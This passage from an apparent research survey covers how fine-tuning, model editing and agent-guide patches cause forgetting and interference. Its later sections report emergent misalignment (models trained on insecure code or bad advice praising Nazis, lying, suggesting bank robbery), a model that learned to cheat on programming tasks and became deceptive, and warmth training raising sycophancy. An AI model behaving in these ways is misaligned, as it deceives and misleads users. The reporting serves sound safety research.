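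Whether a model appears more or less safe after fine-tuning also depends on the test. After training on school maths, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on requests from BeaverTails. During training on Alpaca, the smallest model often gave fewer harmful replies but complied with more harmful requests, because a model can comply partly without saying anything dangerous. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for checking and repairing safety after fine-tuning, runs several benchmarks for this reason.

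The two papers partly measure different things, because one changed all the parameters with 100 examples and the other trained small added matrices on thousands. Timing may also matter. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw safety generally worsen in the first one or two passes through the data and improve later. This resembles the collapse and recovery of old facts, although they say the cause is unclear.

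Differences between tests can't explain all of the inconsistency, however. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their general-purpose counterparts on the same benchmark. Medical training improved safety in the UltraMedical family, worsened it in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, and had effects that depended on model size in MedGemma. The developers' training methods might explain these differences, which would mean that "harmless fine-tuning" is too broad a category to have one effect.

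### Replay and divergence penalties

The oldest remedy is to replay original examples, meaning to mix some of them into the patch. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows why this should help, in a model that gives a share $\beta$ of its probability to old behaviour and the rest to new. If the two kinds of output don't overlap, the model reproduces each kind perfectly, and a share $\alpha$ of the training data is old, the part of the loss that depends on $\beta$ is

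$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{\beta}+(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

This loss is smallest when $\beta=\alpha$. Without old examples, it reduces to $-\log(1-\beta)$, which keeps falling until the old behaviour has no probability left. The paper calls this a caricature. A real model can adjust its probabilities to the behaviour each request calls for, so it doesn't have to divide them so crudely.

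In the biography experiment, mixing in 20% of the old data let the model realign with the old questions and recover its accuracy. This requires the old data, which someone who downloads a model usually doesn't have. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a partial substitute. The researchers had the trained model write new replies for 5% of the safety training data, then added these to a set of maths problems. Replaying old data also protects only the behaviour that the data covers, as the PAWS score of Ribeiro and Lundberg's template patch suggests.

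Zheng and colleagues tested remedies that need no old data and found that keeping the model's lowest layers fixed worked best. This raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, still far below the original accuracy of nearly 100%. The other remedies reached at most 22%.

A divergence penalty constrains the model's outputs instead. The training program runs the old model alongside the new one and penalises every departure from the old model's probabilities, which takes extra computation. The hard part is choosing the inputs on which to compare the two models. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves an upper limit on the loss of reward on an old task, and this limit depends on the divergence measured on text from that task. Standard reinforcement learning penalises divergence only on the current task, which protects the old one only if the two kinds of data are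 similar. For the religion patch, a penalty computed on sentences about mosques might do nothing to preserve the model's behaviour on film reviews.

This seems to contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, who predict forgetting from divergence on the new task alone. But they compared models trained without any such penalty. In those models, divergence on the new task may correlate with divergence elsewhere, and a penalty that reduces only the first could remove that correlation.

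### Smaller steps and low-rank updates

Lowering the learning rate is the easiest change to make, and its main drawback is longer training. Palit and colleagues found that a higher rate deepened the collapse of old facts, though this part of the damage later reversed. The effect can differ between behaviours in the same model. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that when a Mistral model was fine-tuned on Alpaca at ten times the paper's usual learning rate, its safety score fell slightly but its helpfulness fell a lot. The model had already been trained to keep its safety, so the difference may be larger than usual. Lin and colleagues recommend starting with a small learning rate and, if that isn't enough, adding their own method, which gives individual word pieces in the training data different weights in the loss.

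Low-rank updates such as LoRA limit how the parameters can change. They generally cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but they don't guarantee safety, since every change in the table above came from LoRA. SafeLoRA, a variant, compares a model's weights before and after its original safety training and keeps the update close to the difference between them. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on school maths, the safest SafeLoRA version reduced harmful replies from 6.9% to 2.5%, but maths accuracy dropped from 68% to 50%. A version chosen for accuracy kept it at 68% and reduced harmful replies to 3.2%. On science questions, however, SafeLoRA made the larger Qwen model less accurate and less safe.

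### Training on the model's own replies

Reinforcement learning changes a model less because it trains on replies the model already gives. In the example with replies A, B and C, a model that samples its own answers mostly produces A, and training makes A more likely. Training on a dataset that happens to contain only B replaces A with B for no benefit. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses this kind of forgetting in a simple linear classifier and shows that entirely correct examples can cause it if they also teach an arbitrary style, because learning the style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers.

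Other experiments have shown the same advantage. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models lost almost none of their ability to follow instructions after reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning also caused less forgetting in Qwen2.5-3B and less disruption of the internal components it used for earlier skills, but the model learned the new task more slowly. Reinforcement learning also needs a way to score replies automatically, which is easy for maths problems but hard for a warm greeting to a neighbour.

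*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need a score. The researchers show the model a good example in its prompt, then use the resulting probabilities to train the same model, without the example, on replies it writes itself. This gave higher accuracy on new tasks than supervised fine-tuning and substantially less forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) isolates the reason for the benefit in a related method. The model was its own teacher in both conditions, but training it to copy the teacher's replies led to more forgetting and worse programming than training it on the probabilities the teacher assigned to the student's replies.

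But training a model on its own replies doesn't protect it from forgetting if the teacher tends to reply differently. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) compares such a teacher with an ideal one that makes successful replies more likely without changing their relative proportions. Any change in those proportions adds to the divergence, and it accounts for the whole gap between 0.58 and 3.04 in the table of replies. The paper's inference that this leads to more forgetting assumes that divergence predicts forgetting, which is uncertain because the correlations are mixed.

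Little of this applies to the sentiment classifier. "I'm Muslim" has only one correct label, which leaves little room for shortcuts.

### Surgical fine-tuning and closed-form repair

Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, combine several of these methods in a patch for Nemotron-3.5, an NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters. On long programming tasks, such models often reason well but repeat a step that has failed or declare unfinished work done. The patch data came from 1,590 successful attempts by a stronger model. Only the actions, fewer than 6% of the word pieces, counted towards the usual loss. For the reasoning, training added a penalty

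$$k_3(R)=e^{R}-R-1$$

where $R$ is the average difference between the old and new models' log-probabilities over the reasoning in one attempt. The penalty is zero when $R$ is zero and grows in both directions. Because $R$ is an average, a rise on one word and an equal fall on another cancel out, so the penalty limits only the net drift.

With LoRA, a low learning rate and a single pass through the data, the adapted weights changed by about 0.003% in overall size. Computers store weights with limited precision, so rounding can erase such a small change entirely. It removed about two-thirds of the update when Sandha and colleagues merged it into the model. They then rounded the weights at every training step, so that training improved the part of the update that would survive. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at the command line, the patched model scored 69.1. An ordinary LoRA patch with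 the same data scored 63.5, and the unpatched model scored 63.3 in the same set-up. (The advertised gain of 8.4 points uses NVIDIA's own figure of 60.7 for the unpatched model.) The ordinary patch's result is a reason to check that a patch works before crediting it with avoiding forgetting, because a patch that has no effect will also cause no forgetting.

On six benchmarks of general ability, neither of the two released versions lost more than 0.8 points. The version with lower-precision weights was also tested on LiveBench 2.0, where it gained 10.9 points in coding but lost 3.1 in research. A small update apparently doesn't guarantee that every other skill remains unchanged, though a single difference of that size could be noise.

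*Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ASTRA, a method that uses no gradient training to repair code models that rely on outdated functions from software libraries. ASTRA runs the model on the correct program and finds every word piece where the model doesn't favour the right choice by a safe margin. It then selects a few neurons in the late layers and solves a system of linear equations for the change in their outputs that corrects all these pieces together. It repeats the calculation up to ten times because the equations are only approximate. When Gu and colleagues instead corrected the pieces one after another, the success rate fell by 34 points, because each correction interfered with earlier ones in the same patch.

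A repair takes 2.7 seconds on average. Gu and colleagues measured side effects separately. They repaired the model on one programming problem, then compared its answers on 32 other problems with the reference solutions. The last two columns give the relative change in BLEU, a measure of overlap with the reference text, averaged over 132 repairs.

| Model | Python tasks solved before | After low-rank repair | After ASTRA | Side effect, low-rank | Side effect, ASTRA |
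|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | 7.4% | 7.7% | 40.2% | −0.15% | −4.11% |
| OpenCoder-8B | 17.4% | 23.5% | 61.9% | +0.09% | −0.14% |
| OxCoder-9B | 20.3% | 45.2% | 47.3% | −2.37% | −2.03% |

ASTRA did the most damage to the smallest model. Gu and colleagues point out that changing the same number of neurons affects a larger share of a small network, and that they had chosen their settings on the larger models. Low-rank repair left the small model almost intact but also repaired almost nothing in it. On OxCoder-9B, it worked nearly as well as ASTRA and had about the same side effects.

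BLEU is a rough measure of harm because it scores how closely a program matches the reference, which doesn't determine whether the program works. On the smallest model, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference even rose slightly after ASTRA's repairs. Gu and colleagues still advise checking for regressions before accepting a patch.

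## Conflicts between separately taught concepts

A patch can leave a model's behaviour on the original data intact and still undo an earlier patch. For example, one developer may teach the classifier that religion is neutral, and a colleague who doesn't know about that patch may later teach it that "love X" is positive. The two concepts conflict when X is a religion. As a model learns more concepts, there are more that a later patch can damage.

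### Pairs, triples and order

With $k$ concepts, $k(k-1)/2$ pairs might interfere, which is 45 pairs for 10 concepts and 4,950 for 100. Checking these pairs is in addition to the $k$ checks against the original data. If one pair in a hundred interferes, a developer with 10 concepts will probably see no conflict, while one with 100 concepts should expect about 50.

Checking every pair of concepts can still miss conflicts. Suppose the model scores "positive" 1 point higher than "neutral" on the sentence "I love Islam", and each of three patches raises the neutral score by 0.4. Any two patches raise it by 0.8, which leaves the label positive, but all three raise it by 1.2, which changes the label to neutral. A hundred concepts form 161,700 triples, which is too many to test.

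Order matters when concepts are taught one after another. In the least-squares example, fine-tuning on the concept point alone raised the answer to the original point from 2 to 2.5. If the two points stand for two concepts, whichever is taught first ends up with this error. Alternating between the concepts halves the error each time, and the weights approach the joint solution, [2/3, 4/3, 2/3]. When people teach concepts separately, this correction happens only if someone returns to the earlier examples, so CoAlign checks each update against all earlier local models.

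### Two pairs of concepts about duplicate questions

Khani and Ribeiro measured this kind of damage in the duplicate-question classifier, using two pairs of concepts. One was the pair about synonyms and "less X". In the other, which they considered more likely to interfere, the earlier concept was that "a positive person" means the same as "a person who is not negative", and the new one was that a modifier changes a question's meaning. The right answers don't conflict, but a classifier that concludes from the new concept that extra words always make a new question will get the earlier one wrong.

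For each pair of concepts and each tool, they fine-tuned one model on the earlier concept's examples and another on the examples of both concepts. They then generated new test items for the earlier concept and labelled 50 items on which the two models disagreed.

| New concept | Source of training examples | Answers broken | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modifiers (likely to interfere) | AdaTest | 24 | 2 |
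| Modifiers (likely to interfere) | CoAlign | 7 | 5 |
| "Less X" (similar) | AdaTest | 18 | 18 |
| "Less X" (similar) | CoAlign | 9 | 20 |

The difference between 24 and 7 is too large to be due to chance in the choice of 50 items. The difference between 18 and 9 is borderline, at 18 percentage points with a margin of error of about 17 points.

These counts don't measure how often the new concept breaks answers, because every item was chosen for having a changed answer. If the two models disagreed on 2% of the earlier concept's inputs, 24 broken answers out of 50 would mean that the new concept broke the answers to about 1% of those inputs, or about 14% if the models disagreed on 30%.

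The rows also don't add up to 50. The task has only two labels, so whenever the models disagree on a clear item, one of them is right. The missing items must be those that Khani and Ribeiro set aside as invalid, outside the concept or unclear. In the first pair, that leaves only 12 usable items for CoAlign, 7 of them broken, and 26 for AdaTest, 24 of them broken. CoAlign still looks better, but on much less evidence than 50 items would give. It also started from AdaTest's examples and added its own, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data. Some of the changes may also be random effects of retraining.

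Another experiment taught several concepts at once and recorded the accuracy on the weakest. One model learned two rules of inference: that what holds for all cats holds for all small cats, and that what holds for some small cats holds for some cats. The other learned to judge reviews from four new product categories. This simplified CoAlign picked examples from an existing pool instead of having GPT-3 write them. The comparison methods picked examples at random or chose those on which the model was least certain. The figures are averages over ten runs:

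| Accuracy | Random choice | Least certain | CoAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, average | 89.6% | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| Inference, worst concept | 87.7% | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Reviews, average | 87.6% | 87.9% | 88.2% |
| Reviews, worst concept | 85.3% | 85.9% | 86.0% |

Accuracy on the weakest concept was never far below the average, and CoAlign's lead over the simpler uncertainty method was at most 0.3 points. But without the accuracy each concept reaches when taught alone, these figures don't show whether a concept scored lower because others interfered with it or because it was harder to learn.

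### Whether related concepts help or hurt

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, varied how closely related the concepts were. Each concept was a noun, such as "dog", together with facts about it. They took 1,000 real concepts from a public database and gave each an invented name, so that the models couldn't answer from their earlier training. They then trained the models further on sentences that stated these facts, using next-word prediction as in the original training.

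Each target concept was trained together with 100 others, which were the most similar to it, moderately similar, or the least similar. The test asked for the target's facts in new wording. The table gives the average probability of the right answer:

| Model | With most related | With moderately related | With least related |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 57.5% | 67.2% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 75.4% | 81.1% | 87.7% |
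| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.7% | 82.8% | 88.1% |

Related concepts hurt each other in all four models, but in the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, they mainly slowed learning down. With 100 companions, that model scored between 85.1% and 86.7% in all three conditions because the task was too easy for it. The figures in the table come from a harder version with the 20 most, middle or least similar concepts. Even there, the gap between conditions was widest in the middle of training and then narrowed.

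Yao and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment with companions whose answers shared no words with the target's, because similar concepts often share answer words and this might have explained the result. The gap between related and unrelated companions was still 11.6 points, compared with about 18 in the main experiment. Shared answer words actually helped slightly. The researchers also traced which internal connections GPT-2 needed to recall each concept and found more overlap between related concepts. This fits the shared-parameter explanation, but it is only a correlation.

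Learning one kind of fact about a concept could help a model with other kinds of fact about it. One model first learned category facts, such as that a dog is an animal. Its raw score for correct answers about synonyms and antonyms was then 64% higher than that of a model that had first read biographies. The percentage means little because raw scores have no natural zero, and some of the gain may come from practice with the invented names. Learning properties first helped with categories much more than learning categories first helped with properties.

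Khani and Ribeiro's result for a pair of similar concepts seems to contradict the table above, because CoAlign's examples corrected more answers than they broke. Teaching related concepts may help when they share a rule and hurt when the model has to attach similar facts to different names, but neither experiment tested this.

### Thousands of small edits

Model editing is the extreme case of separate patches, since a developer may make thousands of corrections to one fact each. Many editing methods change the parameters directly, without ordinary fine-tuning. They rely on a weight matrix $W$ in the model's feed-forward layers that works roughly like a lookup table. A vector $k$, the key, encodes a question such as where the latest Olympic Games were held, and $v=Wk$, the value, encodes the answer. To change the answer for the key $k_1$ to $v_1$, the simplest edit adds

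$$\Delta=\frac{(v_1-Wk_1)\,k_1^{\top}}{k_1^{\top}k_1}$$

to the matrix. The new matrix gives exactly $v_1$ for $k_1$. For any other key $k_2$, the output shifts by the same correction multiplied by $(k_1\cdot k_2)/(k_1\cdot k_1)$, so only facts whose keys are orthogonal to $k_1$ stay the same.

MEMIT, a widely used method, edits many facts at once and penalises changes to a sample of facts it should preserve. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, argue that this compromise gives preservation too little weight, so that the damage builds up over successive edits. Their method takes the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and finds the directions those keys don't use, called the null space. A projection matrix $P$ then confines every edit to these directions. The edit minimises

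$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1-V_1\|^2+\|\Delta P K_p\|^2+\|\Delta P\|^2$$

where $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the keys and values of the new facts and $K_p$ the keys of earlier edits. The first term fits the new facts, the second protects earlier edits, and the third keeps the change small.

An invented example with three-dimensional keys shows what the projection does to other facts. The preserved sample uses only the third direction. The last two columns give the share of the correction that each fact receives, if the edit fits the new fact exactly:

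| Fact | Key | Simple edit | Confined edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 1 | 1 |
| Preserved | (0, 0, 1) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Missing from the sample | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.64 | 1 |

The confined edit doesn't change the preserved fact. But it can use only part of the edited key, so it has to make a larger change there, which affects the fact missing from the sample more than before. The protection covers the listed facts and facts with similar keys.

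Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, replacing true answers with false ones. Llama 3 8B then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of the edits with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. Choosing at random between the two answers would score 50%. On six tests of general ability, models edited with older methods scored close to zero after 2,000 edits, while models edited with AlphaEdit kept their original scores through 3,000. But MEMIT, one of the older methods, did much better in GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, where it reached 98.6%.

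Even with AlphaEdit, the score on closely related facts that should not have changed fell from 89.5% to 67.9% in Llama 3. The method's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the sampled keys and only if the null space is exact. In practice, few directions are completely unused, so the method also allows changes along directions that the sample uses very little. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) cites later work that measured the resulting leakage and how it accumulates over successive edits.

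Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main results for 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table gives the share of all edits so far for which the model preferred the new answer:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
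| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

By 5,000 edits, all four models were choosing between the old and new answers no better than chance. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its ability to tell harmful from harmless requests on XSTest dropped sharply after about 5,000.

GPT-J's recovery is hard to believe, since 5,000 further edits are unlikely to repair the damage from the first 5,000. Suresh and Hariharan don't settle whether the recovery is real or a measurement error. They also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text even when the new answers scored well, and they couldn't determine whether the edits or the published code caused this. AlphaEdit failed almost completely on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, perhaps because their layers are built differently. The experiment is good evidence that the protection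 has limits, but weak evidence that it fails at 5,000 edits in particular.

Explanations of the collapse differ. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that repeated edits disrupt the dominant directions of the weight matrices, on which general ability depends. Protecting these directions largely preserved general ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to changes in directions that the model's internal vectors barely use, where even a small edit is large by comparison. The resulting distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits in an idealised model, and in real models the directions also drift.

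A few edits do much less harm. In *KnowledgeSmith* (2025), accuracy on the first edited fact fell from 55.0% to 53.5% after four more edits. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) taught new facts in five successive batches by training on stories and questions. Performance on earlier batches declined modestly, and MMLU scores didn't fall.

### Patches written as instructions

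Patches can interfere even when the parameters don't change. *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improved a written guide for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in steps with software tools. These agents read the guide before each spreadsheet-editing task. After each attempt, a model proposed a patch to the guide, such as a rule to recalculate formulas after every change.

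In one experiment, Ni and colleagues added patches one at a time, always choosing the one that did best on a small validation set. One round corrected 57 tasks and broke 21 that had worked before, and another corrected 26 and broke 46. None of the patches came from the tasks that broke. Most of the corrected tasks were related to the patch, while most of the broken ones weren't. A likely reason is that the agent reads the whole guide for every task, including rules meant for other tasks.

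Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because agents vary from one run to the next. With the original guide, the larger agent's pass rate had a standard deviation of 8 points across three runs. Rerunning the agents with the same guide would show how much of the breakage is random.

The same instructions can also help one model and hurt another. The original guide, written by people at Anthropic, raised the pass rate from 27.7% to 48.3% for a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, but lowered it from 19.0% to 9.7% for a version with 35 billion.

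Merging all the patches in a single process gave somewhat higher pass rates than editing the guide after each failed attempt (65.8% versus 61.8% for the larger model, and 27.0% versus 26.0% for the smaller). On two other scores, the smaller model did better with one-by-one editing. Merging had a clearer advantage in speed, taking about 3 minutes instead of 60.

### Joint retraining, separate modules and merging

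Joint retraining uses the examples of all concepts together, so no concept benefits from being taught last. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) found that editing 10,000 facts in one batch still worked, while making the same number of edits in sequence worked far less well, so the number of edits alone does not explain the problem. The paper also gives a sequential method that produces the same result after every edit as one large batch.

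Ordinary fine-tuning has no exact equivalent of this, so the developer has to keep everyone's examples and train on them again. For the original data, a selection may be enough. CoAlign uses the original examples on which the first and the current model disagree most. Yao and colleagues taught GPT-2 Large recent facts and then trained it on biographies. Afterwards it answered only 1.9% of the questions about those facts. Replaying the examples for a randomly chosen 1% of the concepts raised this to 11.8%, and choosing the concepts by the density of their internal connections raised it to 22.5%. With 10% of the concepts, random choice reached 60.9% and choice by density reached 69.2%.

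Joint training doesn't remove all interference. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, related concepts interfered with each other even though the models learned them together. Joint training also doesn't provide contrasting examples, which someone still has to write.

To keep corrections from changing the same parameters, some methods store each one in an added component and leave the original parameters unchanged. A selector decides which inputs each component handles. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared two such methods, GRACE and WISE, with fine-tuning on models that answer questions about images. After 250 edits, two forms of fine-tuning had reduced accuracy to almost zero on both Qwen models. GRACE and WISE looked more stable, but mainly because they left unrelated answers unchanged, while their edits worked less and less often. WISE did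 about as badly on recent edits as on early ones, which suggests that the stored edits interfered with each other.

Modules also help little when an input belongs to more than one concept. "I love Islam" belongs to both the religion concept and the "love X" concept. If the selector sends it to a module trained only on neutral sentences about religion, the answer will probably be neutral. Selecting written advice by input also did worse than using a single guide in the spreadsheet experiments. When Ni and colleagues retrieved only the stored lesson closest to each task, the larger model passed 56.0% of tasks and the smaller 20.5%, compared with 69.8% and 29.7% with one merged guide.

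Merging combines the parameters of models that were trained separately. In the least-squares example, the models trained on one point each have the weights [1, 1, 0] and [0, 1, 1]. Their average gives 1.5 for both points, which is too low, and their sum gives 3, which is too high. Two-thirds of the sum is exactly the joint solution. If the two inputs were orthogonal, the plain sum would be right. The correct factor therefore depends on how much the concepts overlap, and when several concepts overlap unevenly, there may be no single factor that works for all of them. *FedAlphaEdit* uses null-space editing to combine edits that different parties have made separately. Whoever merges the models still needs examples from every concept to test the result.

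## Traits that spread beyond the trained task

In most of the cases so far, the broken answers shared a word, a subject or a kind of reply with the patch, so a developer who knew the patch could guess which answers to check. Fine-tuning can also change a trait that matters in every conversation, such as honesty. The damage may then appear on inputs that share neither words nor subject with the training examples.

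### From insecure code to bank robbery

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for security flaws, and the replies didn't mention them. Afterwards the model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

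Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced this result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, and also replaced the code with advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a copy of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

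Training on every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the matching correct answers did not, so the subject matter and the extra training can't explain the change on their own. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, such as advice never to see a doctor. OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, also became misaligned without bad replies to imitate, when reinforcement learning rewarded it for inaccurate answers.

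Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. They asked it open-ended questions unrelated to the training data, and a model judge picked out the answers that were coherent but harmful:

| Subject of the training data | Trained on bad answers | Trained on good answers |
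|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Law | 25.3% | 0.3% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| Security | 26.3% | 0.1% |

Before fine-tuning, the rate was 0.1%. The effect was large for three of the subjects but small for code, where even good answers raised the rate slightly. Each figure comes from a single training run.

The effect also depends heavily on the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) stresses that it is uneven across questions. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six small models trained on equal parts bad advice and ordinary conversation became clearly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18%. Wang and colleagues found a milder effect with realistic data. A model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive but not broadly malicious.

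The length of the training answers can also affect misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained alternately on bad and good financial advice. Forty good examples seemed to cure the misalignment, and a second round of bad advice didn't bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the lengths were matched, the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again, and the rapid cure largely disappeared. This result is a reason to check for differences in length and format in similar cures, such as the one Wang and colleagues reported, in which about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code.

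### A character learned in original training

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to a persona, a kind of character that the model learned to imitate from its original training text. A malicious or reckless character might give bad advice about cars. If fine-tuning on such advice makes that character more likely, the model also takes on the character's other habits.

They looked for this character inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal vectors into features. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They added these features, one at a time, to the original model's vectors to see which ones changed its behaviour. Ten stood out, and they named the strongest the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it produced misaligned answers without any fine-tuning, while subtracting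 it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The feature was active in every misaligned model they examined. After o3-mini was trained on insecure code, its written reasoning mentioned a "bad boy persona".

Narrow training can misalign a model even when the model has no safety training to forget. Wang and colleagues used bad advice to fine-tune a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. Forgetting safety training may still contribute to misalignment in other models. Kaczér and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on harmless data also causes some misalignment, though much less.

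Insecure code is a somewhat artificial case for studying patches, because no developer would intentionally teach a model to give bad answers. A patch that teaches something desirable is closer to normal practice.

### Warmth and wrong answers

Developers often want their chatbots to sound friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what else changes when models are trained to sound warmer. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make them warmer without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

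Warmth training raised the error rate on test questions with checkable answers by 8.6 percentage points for medicine, 8.4 for common misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for general knowledge. The paper's summary gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but its statistical estimate of the average effect is 7.4 points.

The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 percentage points when users expressed sadness, and to 11 points when they stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Agreeing with a user's mistake is a form of sycophancy, and the warm models were about 40% more likely to do it than the original ones. Some of the 11-point gap must come from the general loss of accuracy, since the warm models also made more errors when users stated no belief.

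Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other causes:

- The models might have lost general ability. But on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics they did about as well as before, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before.
- Warm replies were shorter, 734 characters on average against 877. Adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
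- Any fine-tuning on these conversations might have caused the errors. Three of the models therefore also trained on the same replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower.

The cold versions are the most convincing control, because they were trained on the same conversations and differed mainly in style. The researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with their originals, so they may have missed cases where GPT-4o softened facts along with the tone. But when they instructed three of the unmodified models to be warm, accuracy also fell, though by less and not as consistently. Errors in the rewriting can't explain that drop, because these models weren't trained on the rewritten messages.

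People often soften hard truths to be kind, so warmth and inaccuracy probably occur together in the text that models learn from. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this as one cause of the loss of accuracy. Another is that people who rate chatbot replies may reward warmth over correctness. The loss is interference in the strict sense because a warm style doesn't require false answers: a model can comfort a sad user and still say that the Earth is round.

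### A reward for goblins

A reward can also teach a model a habit that nobody intended. The fullest public account of such a case is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026). After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. An investigation of its verbal habits found that its use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors and didn't seem alarming at first.

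Mentions of goblins became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. OpenAI had instructed Nerdy to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

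The instructions accounted for only part of this. During reinforcement learning, a reward signal encouraged the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward favoured the outputs with those words, which taught the model to use them.

However, the reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, and the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in each. Mentions can rise this way and still be heavily concentrated in Nerdy responses. For example, if the word appears in 1% of Nerdy responses and 0.01% of the others, and training quadruples both rates, they become 4% and 0.04%, so the word is still 100 times as common in Nerdy responses.

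The habit also continued after OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. Rewarded replies contain the word, so the model writes it more often. Some of the model's replies then become training examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the word more likely still. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI added a written instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress mentions of the creatures.

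This account comes from the company's own investigation and doesn't include the direct test, which would be a second training run without the reward. The comparison of rewards and the parallel rise in both conditions still support it well. The final step is less certain, because finding the words in GPT-5.5's data doesn't show how much of the increase those examples caused.

### Linking two behaviours with documents

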